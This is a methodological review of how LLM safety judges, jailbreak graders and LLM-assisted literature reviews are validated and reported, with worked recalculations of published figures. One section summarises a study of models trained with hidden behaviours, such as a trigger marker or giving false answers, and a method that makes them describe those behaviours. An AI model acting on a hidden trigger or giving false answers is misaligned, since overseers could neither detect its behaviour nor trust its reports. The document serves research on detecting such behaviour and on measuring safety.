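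The team then compared four published safety judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's judge correctly labeled 45% of one Llama model's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. A different threshold would not have helped much. For another judge, the chance that it scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

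These figures apply only to difficult answers. To save money, people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the obvious refusals, which almost any judge would label correctly, so accuracy in an ordinary evaluation would be higher. The labels also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. A published attack success rate counts these flags as successful attacks, but by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.)

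Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The human raters counted an answer as harmful if the model was willing to help, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that requires usable detail will sometimes label such an answer as not harmful without having misread it.

Repeated attempts make false flags more damaging, because evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many answers to a request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a request with 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one flag. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's precision. A report should give the number of answers per request and how many of them the judge flagged.

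Judges make the same mistakes, so using a panel of them doesn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. When three judges all mislabelled an answer, the fourth usually did too. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on such answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have stayed at about 59%.

### Disagreement over what "unsafe" means

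*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six judges with one another. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests involving regulated advice or automated decisions, such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response. The table shows results for four of these questions on the English responses, giving raw agreement between judges and then Krippendorff's alpha.

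| Question | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95%, 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 90%, 0.19 | 90%, 0.78 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82%, 0.13 | 81%, 0.52 |

On helpfulness, 90% raw agreement gives an alpha of 0.19 in one column and 0.78 in the other, because nearly all the labels in the first column were the same. On the safety of regulated advice, the judges agreed no more than they would have by guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe, with the explanation that an LLM should not give such advice, and the other judges mostly disagreed.

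That is a dispute about policy, which a written definition could settle. The question "Is the response safe?" leaves "safe" undefined, just as the prompt about offensive posts left "offensive" undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show that the judges differ but not which is right.

GPT-4o-mini was also one of the six judges, and it gave all of its own regulated-advice responses the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. Two judges from other developers, Command-A and Gemma, were almost as uniform, so this may not reflect leniency towards its own work, which the study wasn't designed to test. The study's results table also has identical figures for French and Farsi on all six regulated-advice questions, probably because of a copying error. A reader with the judges' individual verdicts could find the correct numbers in minutes.

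The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks and applied each one's scoring method to all five sets of requests, using answers from 13 open-source models. The table below shows the average unsafe rates for the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, with the same answers scored in every row.

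| Scoring method | Answers counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions method uses an older, small judge and treats almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell take the 97% as a warning that a judge can stop distinguishing between current models. They recommend recalibrating judges as models begin to write longer explanations, hedged answers and partial refusals. In their study, changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate by a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for changing the requests. Scoring had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

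Models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept roughly the same rank under every method, but those in the middle shifted, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places out of 13. To let readers judge such comparisons, Khan and Hadfield-Menell want authors to report the judge's version, settings and prompt, along with the scoring threshold, any policy text given to the judge, the evidence of calibration and the rule for combining verdicts. They also want a list of the scoring methods the authors considered.

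A judge that ranks answers correctly can still produce the wrong rate, so a paper that reports a rate needs to validate more than the ranking. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. Of these, 25 put pairs of answers in the same order as the workers at least 60% of the time, with ties counted as half. Yet the share of answers that the judges considered acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. A safety judge could likewise rank answers well by harmfulness but put the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place.

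### Graders that label compliance as evasion

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders sort the same answers to such requests into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. Here are the labels from five of the graders for 900 answers by one model.

| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
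|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the answers but missed all 128 that the reference labelled compliant, labelling 96 of them evasions and 32 refusals. Its agreement was high only because most of the answers were plain refusals, and a program that labelled every answer a refusal would have reached 72%. A paper that used this grader would report an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 20% if it used Claude Opus 5.

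Researchers often choose small models as graders because a local copy is free to run and doesn't change, so the result of zero would be easy to reproduce.

The grading instructions may explain this, because they describe evasive answers partly by their style, such as the use of disclaimers. The small graders may have gone by the style and overlooked the content. Bin Safi notes that testing this would require changing the instructions. The finding covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to answer with a single word, not classifiers trained specifically for safety or graders told to reason first.

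The reference may also be too low. Human annotators rated 89 of the 900 answers, and their weighted labels gave a compliance rate of 28%, compared with 15% for the reference on the same items. The weighted sample was only as informative as 33 randomly chosen answers, so the human figure has an interval of roughly 16% to 45%.

Bin Safi also measured how often the reference grader's labels changed between repeated calls. Across three calls, the grader gave different labels to 9.9% of these answers and 12.1% of another model's. If almost all of these were two-to-one splits, any two calls gave different labels to about 7% and 8% of answers. Labels were less stable for answers that most calls labelled compliant, at 14% and 18%. The overall compliance rate hardly changed because the label changes mostly cancelled out. For the second model, it was between 16.6% and 17.0% in each of the three passes.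 This noise matters more when a paper reports results for groups of 20 or 30 answers, or presents individual answers as examples.

Decisions made after the labelling had a larger effect. One was whether to count an answer as a refusal or an evasion when the user asked how to cause a harm and the answer explained how to prevent it. Counting such answers as evasions raised the share of non-refusals in Claude Opus 5's labels by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other decisions, it raised that share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%.

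Researchers can also look for some faults without labelling answers by hand. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens answers, none of which should change the verdict. The tool also rewrites answers in ways that should reverse the verdict. In the team's trial, none of the judges was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in layout often caused more errors than paraphrasing. The samples were very small. When the team edited 16 records of agents' actions to contain violations, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and three other judges caught 14 each. The 95% intervals for these detection rates are about 44% to 86% and 64% to 97%, so this is weak evidence that Opus was worse.

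In an early trial on these records, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores often contradicted its written reasoning, so the team used Opus for them instead. A reader could notice such a contradiction only if the authors had archived the judge's complete answers as well as its scores.

### Eight disclosures and the STREAM standard

Bin Safi proposes that every published jailbreak rate come with eight disclosures. The last column compares them with the 14 core items of GUIDE-LLM.

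| Disclosure | Details | Already in GUIDE-LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the grader | Exact version, total and active parameters, calls per answer, voting rule | Mostly |
| Label counts | Number of answers in each class, for every grader | No |
| Grading instructions | Exact text, and how far any revision moved the rate | Text only |
| Answers that deliver nothing harmful | How the rules label non-refusals such as garbled text or advice on prevention | No |
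| Temperature and noise | Settings for both models, and how often the grader disagrees with itself | Settings only |
| Source of the requests | Original benchmark and any filtering | No |
| Human annotation | Sample size, selection, guidelines and blinding, or a statement that nobody did any | Yes, in less detail |
| Two rates | Compliance and non-refusal, side by side | No |

Most of the additions take only a few lines, and the label counts need no extra work. A referee who saw 180 evasions next to zero compliant answers would ask whether anyone had read the evasions. Bin Safi meets seven of the eight items and misses the first only because Google and Anthropic do not disclose their models' sizes. GUIDE-LLM accepts "undisclosed" in such cases, which seems more sensible.

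Like the general checklists, the list does not require error rates. It also omits two facts specific to safety work: whether the judge and the tested model come from the same developer, and which models' answers the researchers used to validate the judge. One sentence could report both: "The judge and the tested model are both from OpenAI; we validated the judge on 400 answers from the previous version."

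The STREAM standard covers the reports that AI companies publish when they release a model, often called model reports or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria, three of which concern automated grading. The report should

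- describe the model used for grading and any changes made to it
- describe the grading process
- state whether anyone compared the grader with human graders or other automated ones.

Either comparison satisfies the last criterion, although a second LLM may share the first one's errors. The STREAM summary checklist includes the level of agreement among human graders, and the same figure would be useful for an automated grader.

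STREAM goes beyond the general checklists in other ways. A report should explain how the developers created the grading criteria and checked their quality, include an example question with an answer, and state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

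### A paper that checked its final labels

Kutsyk and Zieliński's *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) provides a good example of validation in alignment research. They took copies of an open-weight model with hidden behaviours, such as answering in French when a certain marker appears, and trained a small add-on that makes the model describe its own behaviour. They compared the add-on with an older method. Each method produced 500 descriptions in each of eight settings, five for each of 100 questions.

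A judge, reported as the snapshot gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, assessed whether each description matched the hidden behaviour. Other judge prompts sorted the failed descriptions by type, to find those that named a made-up behaviour, and the successful ones into broad and narrow. The paper includes the instructions for all these steps.

Kutsyk and Zieliński validated the judge's final labels instead of checking each step separately. A final label combines several decisions, and they point out that it can be wrong even when most of those decisions are right. They drew samples of 173, 97 and 69 responses for the three tasks, with quotas that ensured enough rare cases. The raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two LLMs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the raters saw the judge's verdict or which method had produced a response, and Kutsyk and Zieliński fixed the guidelines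 in advance. They then weighted the raters' labels to estimate what the results would have been without the judge's errors.

The judge did not do very well. Its kappa with the majority of all raters was 0.53 for matching descriptions to behaviours, 0.38 for spotting made-up behaviours and 0.15 for telling broad descriptions from narrow ones. On the first task, it gave about 25% more positive labels than the human majority. The paper then shows how this affects each main result.

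| Result | With the judge's labels | Corrected with the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Method with more correct descriptions, in seven settings | New method in four, old in three | New method in five, old in two |
| Descriptions that name a made-up behaviour | Old 59%, new 29% | Old 59%, new 35% |
| Broad descriptions by a model trained to give false answers | Old 0, new 420 of 500 | Old about 0, new 110 to 150 |
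| Broad descriptions by a model trained on former German city names | Old 37, new 13 | Old about 4, new about 11 |

The new method still performs better overall, but by less on some measures. The abstract states that it "roughly halves" the rate of made-up behaviours. The rate fell from 59% to 35%, a reduction of about 40%, and with the volunteers' labels alone it fell from 51% to 40%, a reduction of about a fifth. "Roughly halves" is therefore generous, but readers can see this only because the appendix gives the corrected figures.

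Some of the corrections are uncertain. In the German cities setting, the judge accepted 3% of the new method's descriptions, and the correction raised this to 40%. Almost all of the increase comes from about seven rejected descriptions that the raters examined, which is too few to show which method is better there. The volunteers also labelled only part of the samples, and the task on broad and narrow descriptions had just nine usable responses.

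Adding LLM raters was cheap and had some value. On the first task, the first author and the two LLMs agreed more closely with one another than any of them did with the judge, which suggests that the judge's errors were systematic. GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same developer as the judge but agreed with it less (kappa = 0.41) than Claude Opus 5 did (kappa = 0.56). The human labels remain the stronger check, and Kutsyk and Zieliński report human and LLM raters separately.

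### What outsiders can check in company reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard that all three authors had helped to write. The reports were among the most detailed available and predate the standard. Two analysts separately assessed most of the benchmarks before the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results.

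| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for the best-reported benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria did not apply to every benchmark. Seven of the criteria were not met by any report. These include the criteria on example questions, full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, and results that would disprove the conclusions. The Claude 4 report, for instance, describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gives no example, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects recall of facts or an ability to plan.

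The choice of scoring rule can change how models compare even without an LLM judge. The o3 report lists a score of 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developers later published a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, as their recommended method. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The report did state which format it used, but nobody could have worked out the other result from the published scores.

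A company can publish much more than this. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK and its partners, had four models each answer 9,415 risky requests in Chinese, then tested seven safety judges on the 37,660 answers. No judge had both the best recall for unsafe answers and the fewest false alarms on safe ones.

| An outsider can | An outsider cannot |
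|---|---|
| Read every request and answer | Regenerate the answers with the original request files |
| Recalculate the unsafe rate for each model | Read the internal policy that defines "unsafe" |
| See each judge's original output and the label taken from it | See the prompts for the models that produced the reference labels |
| Rerun the seven judges with the published prompts and settings | Repeat the process that settled disagreements over the reference labels |

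The items in the right-hand column matter because the reference labels came from LLMs, and three safety experts audited only some of them. If one of the seven judges makes the same mistakes as those LLMs, it will look more accurate than it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their release supports recalculation but not an independent reconstruction of the reference labels. But anyone who reads Chinese can draw a random sample of the published answers, label them under a written definition of "unsafe", and estimate how often each judge is wrong.

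## Two published accounts checked item by item

A referee often has little more than the paper and its appendix. Two papers from 2026 that used LLMs to process research literature show how much a referee can check from these alone. One used LLMs to choose which papers to read, the other to read them. Both give enough detail for an outsider to find their mistakes.

### Three models that screen papers

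Korn and colleagues searched ten sets of conference proceedings for every full paper that used a generative LLM to automate a software engineering task. They filtered the papers by keywords such as "GPT" and "prompt", then had three LLMs screen the remaining 684. The team then read the papers that passed the screening.

| Item | What the paper gives | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, deepseek-v3-0324, gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20 | – |
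| Access | Each model's API | Dates |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, nothing else configured | Number of runs per paper |
| Prompt | System prompt with the inclusion criteria | Its four worked examples |
| Input | Full text of each paper | How the team got the text out of the PDFs |
| Decision rule | One-word answers; keep a paper if any model answers "include" | What happened to any other answer |
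| Validation | Precision and recall for each model and for all three combined | Number of papers screened by hand; whether the same papers served to choose the prompt |

This is a good record, and a referee could look for the missing items in the team's replication package. The dates of the calls matter even though the paper names snapshots. The Gemini snapshot dates from May 2025, and Korn and colleagues posted the paper, in its only version so far, on 5 January 2026, so the team could have made the calls at any time over more than seven months. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name "deepseek-chat" in the company's API pointed to V3-0324 until 21 August 2025 and then to V3.1. If the team used that name in September, it got a different model from the one in the paper.

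Temperatures below 1.0 did not improve the results, but the paper does not report how many decisions changed between runs.

The most important gap is in the validation. Korn and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one with the highest recall. They measured recall on papers from the 2022 to 2024 editions of one conference, ICSE, and mention no other labelled papers. They probably used the same papers to choose the prompt, and perhaps the models, as they did to report accuracy, so the accuracy figures may be too high. If the four worked examples also came from those proceedings, the prompt contained some of the answers.

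### From percentages back to papers

The paper reports percentages without counts, but a referee can recover them. The combined recall is 98.28%, so the models missed 1.72% of the relevant papers, which is 1 in 58. The other three recall figures also correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 58, and the precision figures then give the number of papers each model accepted.

| Model | Papers accepted | Relevant papers among them | Precision | Recall |
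|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80 | 55 | 68.75% | 94.83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 46 | 88.46% | 79.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | 45 | 86.54% | 77.59% |
| Any of the three | 84 | 57 | 67.86% | 98.28% |

Twice as many relevant papers would give the same percentages, but the filter would then have accepted 168 papers, more than the 162 papers from those years that contained a keyword.

The text of the paper gives the best model's recall as 84.83%, while the table gives 94.83%. The text must be wrong, since no whole number out of 58 gives 84.83% (49 of 58 is 84.48% and 50 of 58 is 86.21%). The second and third models added four papers to the 80 that GPT-4.1 mini had accepted, and two of the four were relevant.

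With 57 of 58 papers found, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is about 91% to 99.7%. In the seven other proceedings, the filter kept 274 of 522 papers, and 233 of those remained after the team had read them. If recall there was also 98%, the filter missed about four relevant papers, and if it was 91%, about 23. The study's best-known result is that only 47 of 286 papers (16%) name an exact model version. With 23 more papers, the share would be between 15% and 23%, depending on how many of those name one, so the conclusion would still hold.

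The interval doesn't account for any tuning on the test papers. A direct check would be to read a random 100 of the 248 papers that the filter rejected from those seven proceedings. If none were relevant, the upper limit on missed papers would be about nine.

### Counts that do not fit together

The any-of-three rule accepts 84 papers from ICSE 2022 to 2024, but the paper's table of the selection process shows only 58 left after the LLM filter for those years. Since 58 is also the number of relevant papers, the team probably carried forward its manual selection. That would be a sensible decision, but the paper lacks the one sentence needed to explain it.

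The team later dropped five of the 58 papers after reading them more closely, so the human labels used to calculate recall were provisional. The filter found either 52 or all 53 of the remaining papers.

Another entry is harder to explain. For one conference in 2024, the count rises from 67 to 71 in a step that should only remove papers. The totals for both rows are correct, so a single typing error is unlikely. A few papers may have moved from one year to another.

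Readers also cannot calculate what share of irrelevant papers the filter accepted. It accepted 27, but the paper says only that the team screened "all papers" from the three years. The share is 26% (27 of 104) if that means the 162 papers with keywords, but below 5% if it means all 638 full papers.

In the acknowledgments, the team says it used generative AI to "support and validate data extraction and filtering". The method section describes the filtering in detail but presents the extraction as the work of six people. The study's main percentages come from the extraction, so a referee should ask what the AI did there and whether those six people saw its answers before recording their own.

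### Several models that read 14,171 papers

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, studied how researchers evaluate natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computers. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026). The team took 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and converted the PDFs to text. Three open-weight models then answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper:

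- whether it addresses an NLG task
- whether it uses automatic metrics
- whether it uses an LLM judge
- whether people evaluated the generated text.

For each "yes", the models also had to list details and copy a sentence from the paper as evidence. A program can search for that sentence in the original. The team took the majority answer. A fourth model then checked the answers and details for the papers the majority had classified as NLG. All this cost about $50.

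Yang, Feldhus and colleagues publish all their prompts, the temperature (1 for every model) and the services they used. They do not give access dates or the number of runs, and the product name "DeepSeek-R1" covered two versions in 2025. The team called this model through DeepSeek's own API. According to DeepSeek, the API's name for its reasoning model stopped pointing to R1 on 21 August 2025. But 1,809 of the papers come from a conference held that November. If the team processed these papers after the conference, the answers attributed to R1 for them came from a later model.

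Those papers make up 44% of the 2025 papers, so a change of model could look like a change in how researchers work. The majority vote limits the effect, because the other two models could outvote the replacement. An access date and the model name returned with each answer would show whether there was a problem.

### Four human checks

The team checked the output in several ways, each of which covers something different.

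| What people checked | Papers | How they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four answers, for papers that the models had classified as NLG | 110 | Two readers per paper; a third settled disagreements | Agreement with the final labels: 77% on NLG, 75% on metrics, 95% on LLM judges, 90% on human evaluation |
| Papers that the models had rejected | 120 | Two readers per paper | Both agreed with the rejection for 117; they split on 3 |
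| The lists of details | 60 | One reader scored each list from 1 to 3 | Averages of 2.52 to 2.91 |
| Comparisons between LLM judges and humans | 90 | Two readers per paper extracted the figures themselves | 89% agreement on whether there was a comparison, but far fewer figures from the model |

In the first check, human readers accepted only 82 of the 110 papers that a majority of the models had classified as NLG. Most disagreements concerned papers that generate something other than ordinary language, such as code, or that only classify text. The published prompt helps explain this, because its question is about natural language but its list of permitted tasks includes "Code Generation". The human guidelines contain the same contradiction.

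Yang, Feldhus and colleagues responded by removing 15 types of task, including code generation, and keeping the 30 most common of the rest. This left 3,334 papers, whose labels are probably more accurate than the 77% suggests.

The readers also learned from the guidelines that the models had already answered "yes" to the first question. This may have made the readers more willing to accept a paper, though they still rejected a quarter. The fourth model, which the team credits with improving the labels, changed the agreement by only two or three papers per question. On human evaluation, DeepSeek-R1 by itself matched the readers slightly more often, at 93%.

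### Figures lost with the tables

The 90-paper check concerns the 433 papers that used both an LLM judge and human evaluation. *Order in the Evaluation Court* reports these as 12.3% of all papers, but 433 of 3,334 is 13.0%. A figure of 12.3% would fit a total of about 3,520 papers, so it may come from an earlier stage of filtering.

A model searched this group for papers that compared the judge's verdicts with the human ones, and found 254. The team then checked 72 papers the model had marked "yes" and 18 it had marked "no". A referee can reconstruct the four counts from the reported agreement and totals.

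| | Model: comparison | Model: no comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: comparison | 66 | 4 |
| Humans: no comparison | 6 | 14 |

The sample contains a higher share of "yes" papers than the full group, so the counts need to be weighted. If the team drew the papers at random within each column, about 233 of the model's 254 "yes" papers and 40 of its 179 "no" papers contain a comparison. That makes 273 papers, or 8.2% of the 3,334, whereas the paper reports fewer than 8%. The uncertainty from the 18 "no" papers alone gives a range of 7.5% to 9.4%. "Fewer than 8%" is therefore too confident, but such comparisons are still rare.

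The model did much worse at extracting the results of these comparisons. A data point is one reported figure, such as a correlation of 0.6 between an LLM's fluency ratings and people's. In papers with a comparison, the model extracted 4.31 data points on average, while the humans extracted 13.86. The human average counts everything that either of two readers found, so one reader alone would probably have found fewer. The model still seems to have missed about two thirds of the data points.

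The values it did extract were mostly right, with 91% within 0.05 of a human-extracted value for the same measure and criterion. A team that checked only the extracted values would have missed the problem. A reader doing the third check in the table above might also have missed it, because it is easy to overlook what is missing when scoring a finished list.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues inspected the prompts and blame the conversion from PDF to text, which lost most of the tables. Papers usually put results for separate criteria in tables and mention the overall result in the text. The model therefore found as many figures for overall quality as the humans did, but only a third to a tenth as many for other criteria. A better model would not have helped, because the numbers were missing from its input. The team could discover this only because its human readers worked from the original PDFs.

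The paper reports 31 data points on overall quality for the model and 31 for the humans, and says that these are 26.3% and 5.9% of their totals. These percentages imply totals of about 118 and 525, but the averages per paper imply about 310 and 970. The percentages seem to come from a subset that the appendix does not describe.

### Conclusions that the extraction can support

The earlier version compared average correlations for different criteria. It reported 0.35 for fluency, for example, and suggested that LLMs struggle to match human judgements of it. Such an average is unreliable if it covers only the results that appeared outside tables.

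In the later version's advice on evaluation, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues use the extraction to support two broader points, that few papers compare their LLM judges with humans and that agreement varies widely between criteria. The first point depends on a yes-or-no label that did fairly well in the human check. The second requires only enough correct values to show the variation. For advice on particular metrics, the team also draws on outside validation studies. It recommends LLM judges only if researchers validate them against humans.

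### Questions for a referee

1. **When did the authors call each model, and under what name?** DeepSeek changed the models behind its API names in August 2025, which leaves doubt about a model in both papers.
2. **Did the authors choose the prompt on the items they used to measure accuracy?** Korn and colleagues probably did, so their 98% recall may be too high.
3. **Does each percentage correspond to a possible count?** No whole number out of 58 gives 84.83%, and 433 of 3,334 is not 12.3%.
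4. **Do the counts follow from one step to the next?** One of the counts in Korn's selection table rises during an exclusion step.
5. **Did anyone read a random sample of what the model rejected?** Yang's team read 120 rejected papers. Korn's team screened three years by hand but reports no such check for the other proceedings.
6. **What did the human readers know about the model's answers?** Yang's guidelines revealed one of them.
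7. **Did the readers work from the original documents?** Text without tables would have hidden most of the missing data points from Yang's readers too.
8. **How much did the model leave out, and was it typical of the rest?** The 91% accuracy of Yang's extracted values says nothing about the missing two thirds, which mostly concerned specific criteria.
9. **Did the authors use AI anywhere that the method section omits?** In Korn's paper, the only mention of AI help with data extraction is in the acknowledgments.
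10. **Would the errors change the conclusion?** Up to 23 missed papers would leave Korn's finding about model versions intact, but missing tables could change Yang's average correlation for a single criterion.

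## How often papers supply the details

Korn's and Yang's papers give a referee enough detail to find their mistakes. Audits that count how many papers report particular details show that most published papers give much less. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology papers against items from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 tests of chatbots that answer medical questions. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of LLMs in tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The table adds four audits from other fields.

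| Field | Audit | Papers from | Papers | Details counted, and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Suh and colleagues | Nov 2022 to Dec 2024 | 246 | Model name 100%; exact version 27.6%; access date 35.8%; full prompts 41.1%; number of attempts 22.8% |
| Health advice | Huo and colleagues | Up to Oct 2023 | 137 | Full description of the version 0.7% (one paper); full settings 0%; nothing about the model's characteristics 26.3% |
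| Tumour boards | Konzmann and colleagues | Jan 2023 to Nov 2025 | 31 | Exact prompts, or enough detail to repeat them, 74%; full settings 10%; test of repeated queries 29% |
| Software engineering | Korn and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | 286 | Model name 92.3%; exact version 16.4%; at least one setting 69.9%; some or all prompts word for word 69.6% |
| Flagship social science journals | Desai and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 27 (50 tasks) | Model 96%; prompt 81%; settings such as temperature 41%; rule for turning answers into labels 15%; tasks with no validation 16% |
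| Computational social science | Baumann and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | 93 | Recommend LLM annotation: 85 papers, of which 48 (56.5%) disregard validation |
| Language generation | Yang and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | 3,334 | LLM judge in 46% of 2025 papers; comparison of a judge with humans in 16% of 2025 papers |

Nearly every paper names its model, but far fewer identify the version. A rerun requires the version, the full prompt and the settings, but the audits mostly count these separately. Of the 246 radiology papers, 68 gave the version, 101 gave the full prompts and at most 41 gave the settings, so at most 41 can have given all three. If papers reported each detail independently of the others, only about five would have given all three. The true number is probably in between, since authors who are careful about one detail tend to be careful about others.

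### What counts as a version or a prompt

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the fields, partly because the studies defined "version" differently. Korn and colleagues accepted only a snapshot or a date, so "gpt-3.5" did not qualify. Desai and colleagues counted a model as reported even if the paper gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which they say was common for commercial models. By that looser standard, the figure for software engineering is 92%, close to the 96% for social science. Huo and colleagues wanted a full description of the version, and Suh and colleagues asked for "the exact version", which leaves open whether "GPT-4 Turbo" would be enough.

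The strict rule may also undercount open-weight models. Some papers in the software engineering audit used CodeLlama, a code-writing model whose release names do not include dates. Its name and size may still be enough for a reader to find the right files.

The studies also differ in what they counted as a reported prompt. Suh and colleagues required the prompt's full text but accepted it in a supplement. Korn and colleagues asked whether the paper itself contained the text, so prompts in a separate replication package may not have counted. When a paper did not give the exact text, Desai and colleagues recorded the sentence that described the prompt, so some of their 22 papers with a "reported" prompt may only paraphrase it.

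Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026) use the strictest definition in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, counting a paper as complete only if it gives the system prompt, the user prompt and the model settings. They found only eight studies to review, and these often gave little or no detail about prompts and settings.

### Percentages of different things

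In language generation, 46% of the 2025 papers used an LLM judge and 16% compared a judge with human judgement, so about 35% of the papers that used a judge validated it. Over the whole period, 679 of the 3,334 papers used a judge, and 254 of those (37%) made the comparison. The "fewer than 8%" that Yang and colleagues report is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge.

In 246 of the other 425 papers with a judge, nobody evaluated the outputs by hand. In the remaining 179, people did evaluate outputs, but the authors reported no comparison with the judge. In about three quarters of those 179, the people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities, such as fluency, so many of these authors could probably have reported how well the two agreed without collecting more labels.

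The share without validation also depends on whether one counts tasks or papers. The eight social science tasks without validation are 16% of all the social science tasks, but they come from six papers, which are 22% of the papers. One of the papers Desai and colleagues reviewed used an LLM to label headlines for four concepts and validated only the concept most central to its research question. A count of papers with any validation would include it.

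Of 246 radiology papers, 51 repeated their queries, and 28 of those analysed how well the answers agreed. That is 55% of the papers that repeated queries, but only 11% of the total.

Some papers omit a detail because the authors had no access to it. A radiologist who typed questions into a chat website, for example, normally could not see or set the model's temperature. The omission still counts against the paper, just as it would if the radiologist had chosen a temperature and not reported it.

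### Tests of LLMs and findings built on LLM labels

Most of the medical and software engineering papers test how well an LLM does a job, so they are less informative about studies like the two-party one. In radiology, 109 of the 246 papers tested LLMs on patient cases. Another 93 dealt with radiology reports, and 28 of those were solely about data extraction, which is closer to using an LLM as a research tool. Of the 93 papers on reports, 43% gave full prompts and 17% gave settings, about the same as in the whole sample. Only 20 gave both the version and the access date.

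The social science audit comes closest to the two-party study, but it covers only 50 tasks, and 21 of them come from papers that evaluate an LLM for social science work. Only 12 papers used LLM labels in the main analysis of a social science question. Five of the eight tasks without validation produced measurements for a paper's main study.

Validation looks much more common in this audit (84% of tasks) than among the papers with LLM judges (37%), but the standards differ. Desai and colleagues accepted any of six kinds of evidence, including agreement with another computer program. Seven papers used an off-the-shelf tool for comparison, and five of those included at least one task for which the authors had not checked the tool.

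The figure from Baumann and colleagues needs the most careful reading. They reviewed 93 papers that benchmark LLMs or give advice on using them, and 77 of these tested models on real datasets. Only 16 did not, so at least 32 of the 48 papers that "disregard" validation must have tested a model themselves. The 48 therefore probably recommend LLM annotation without telling readers to validate it on their own data, which makes the figure evidence of poor advice and only indirectly of poor practice.

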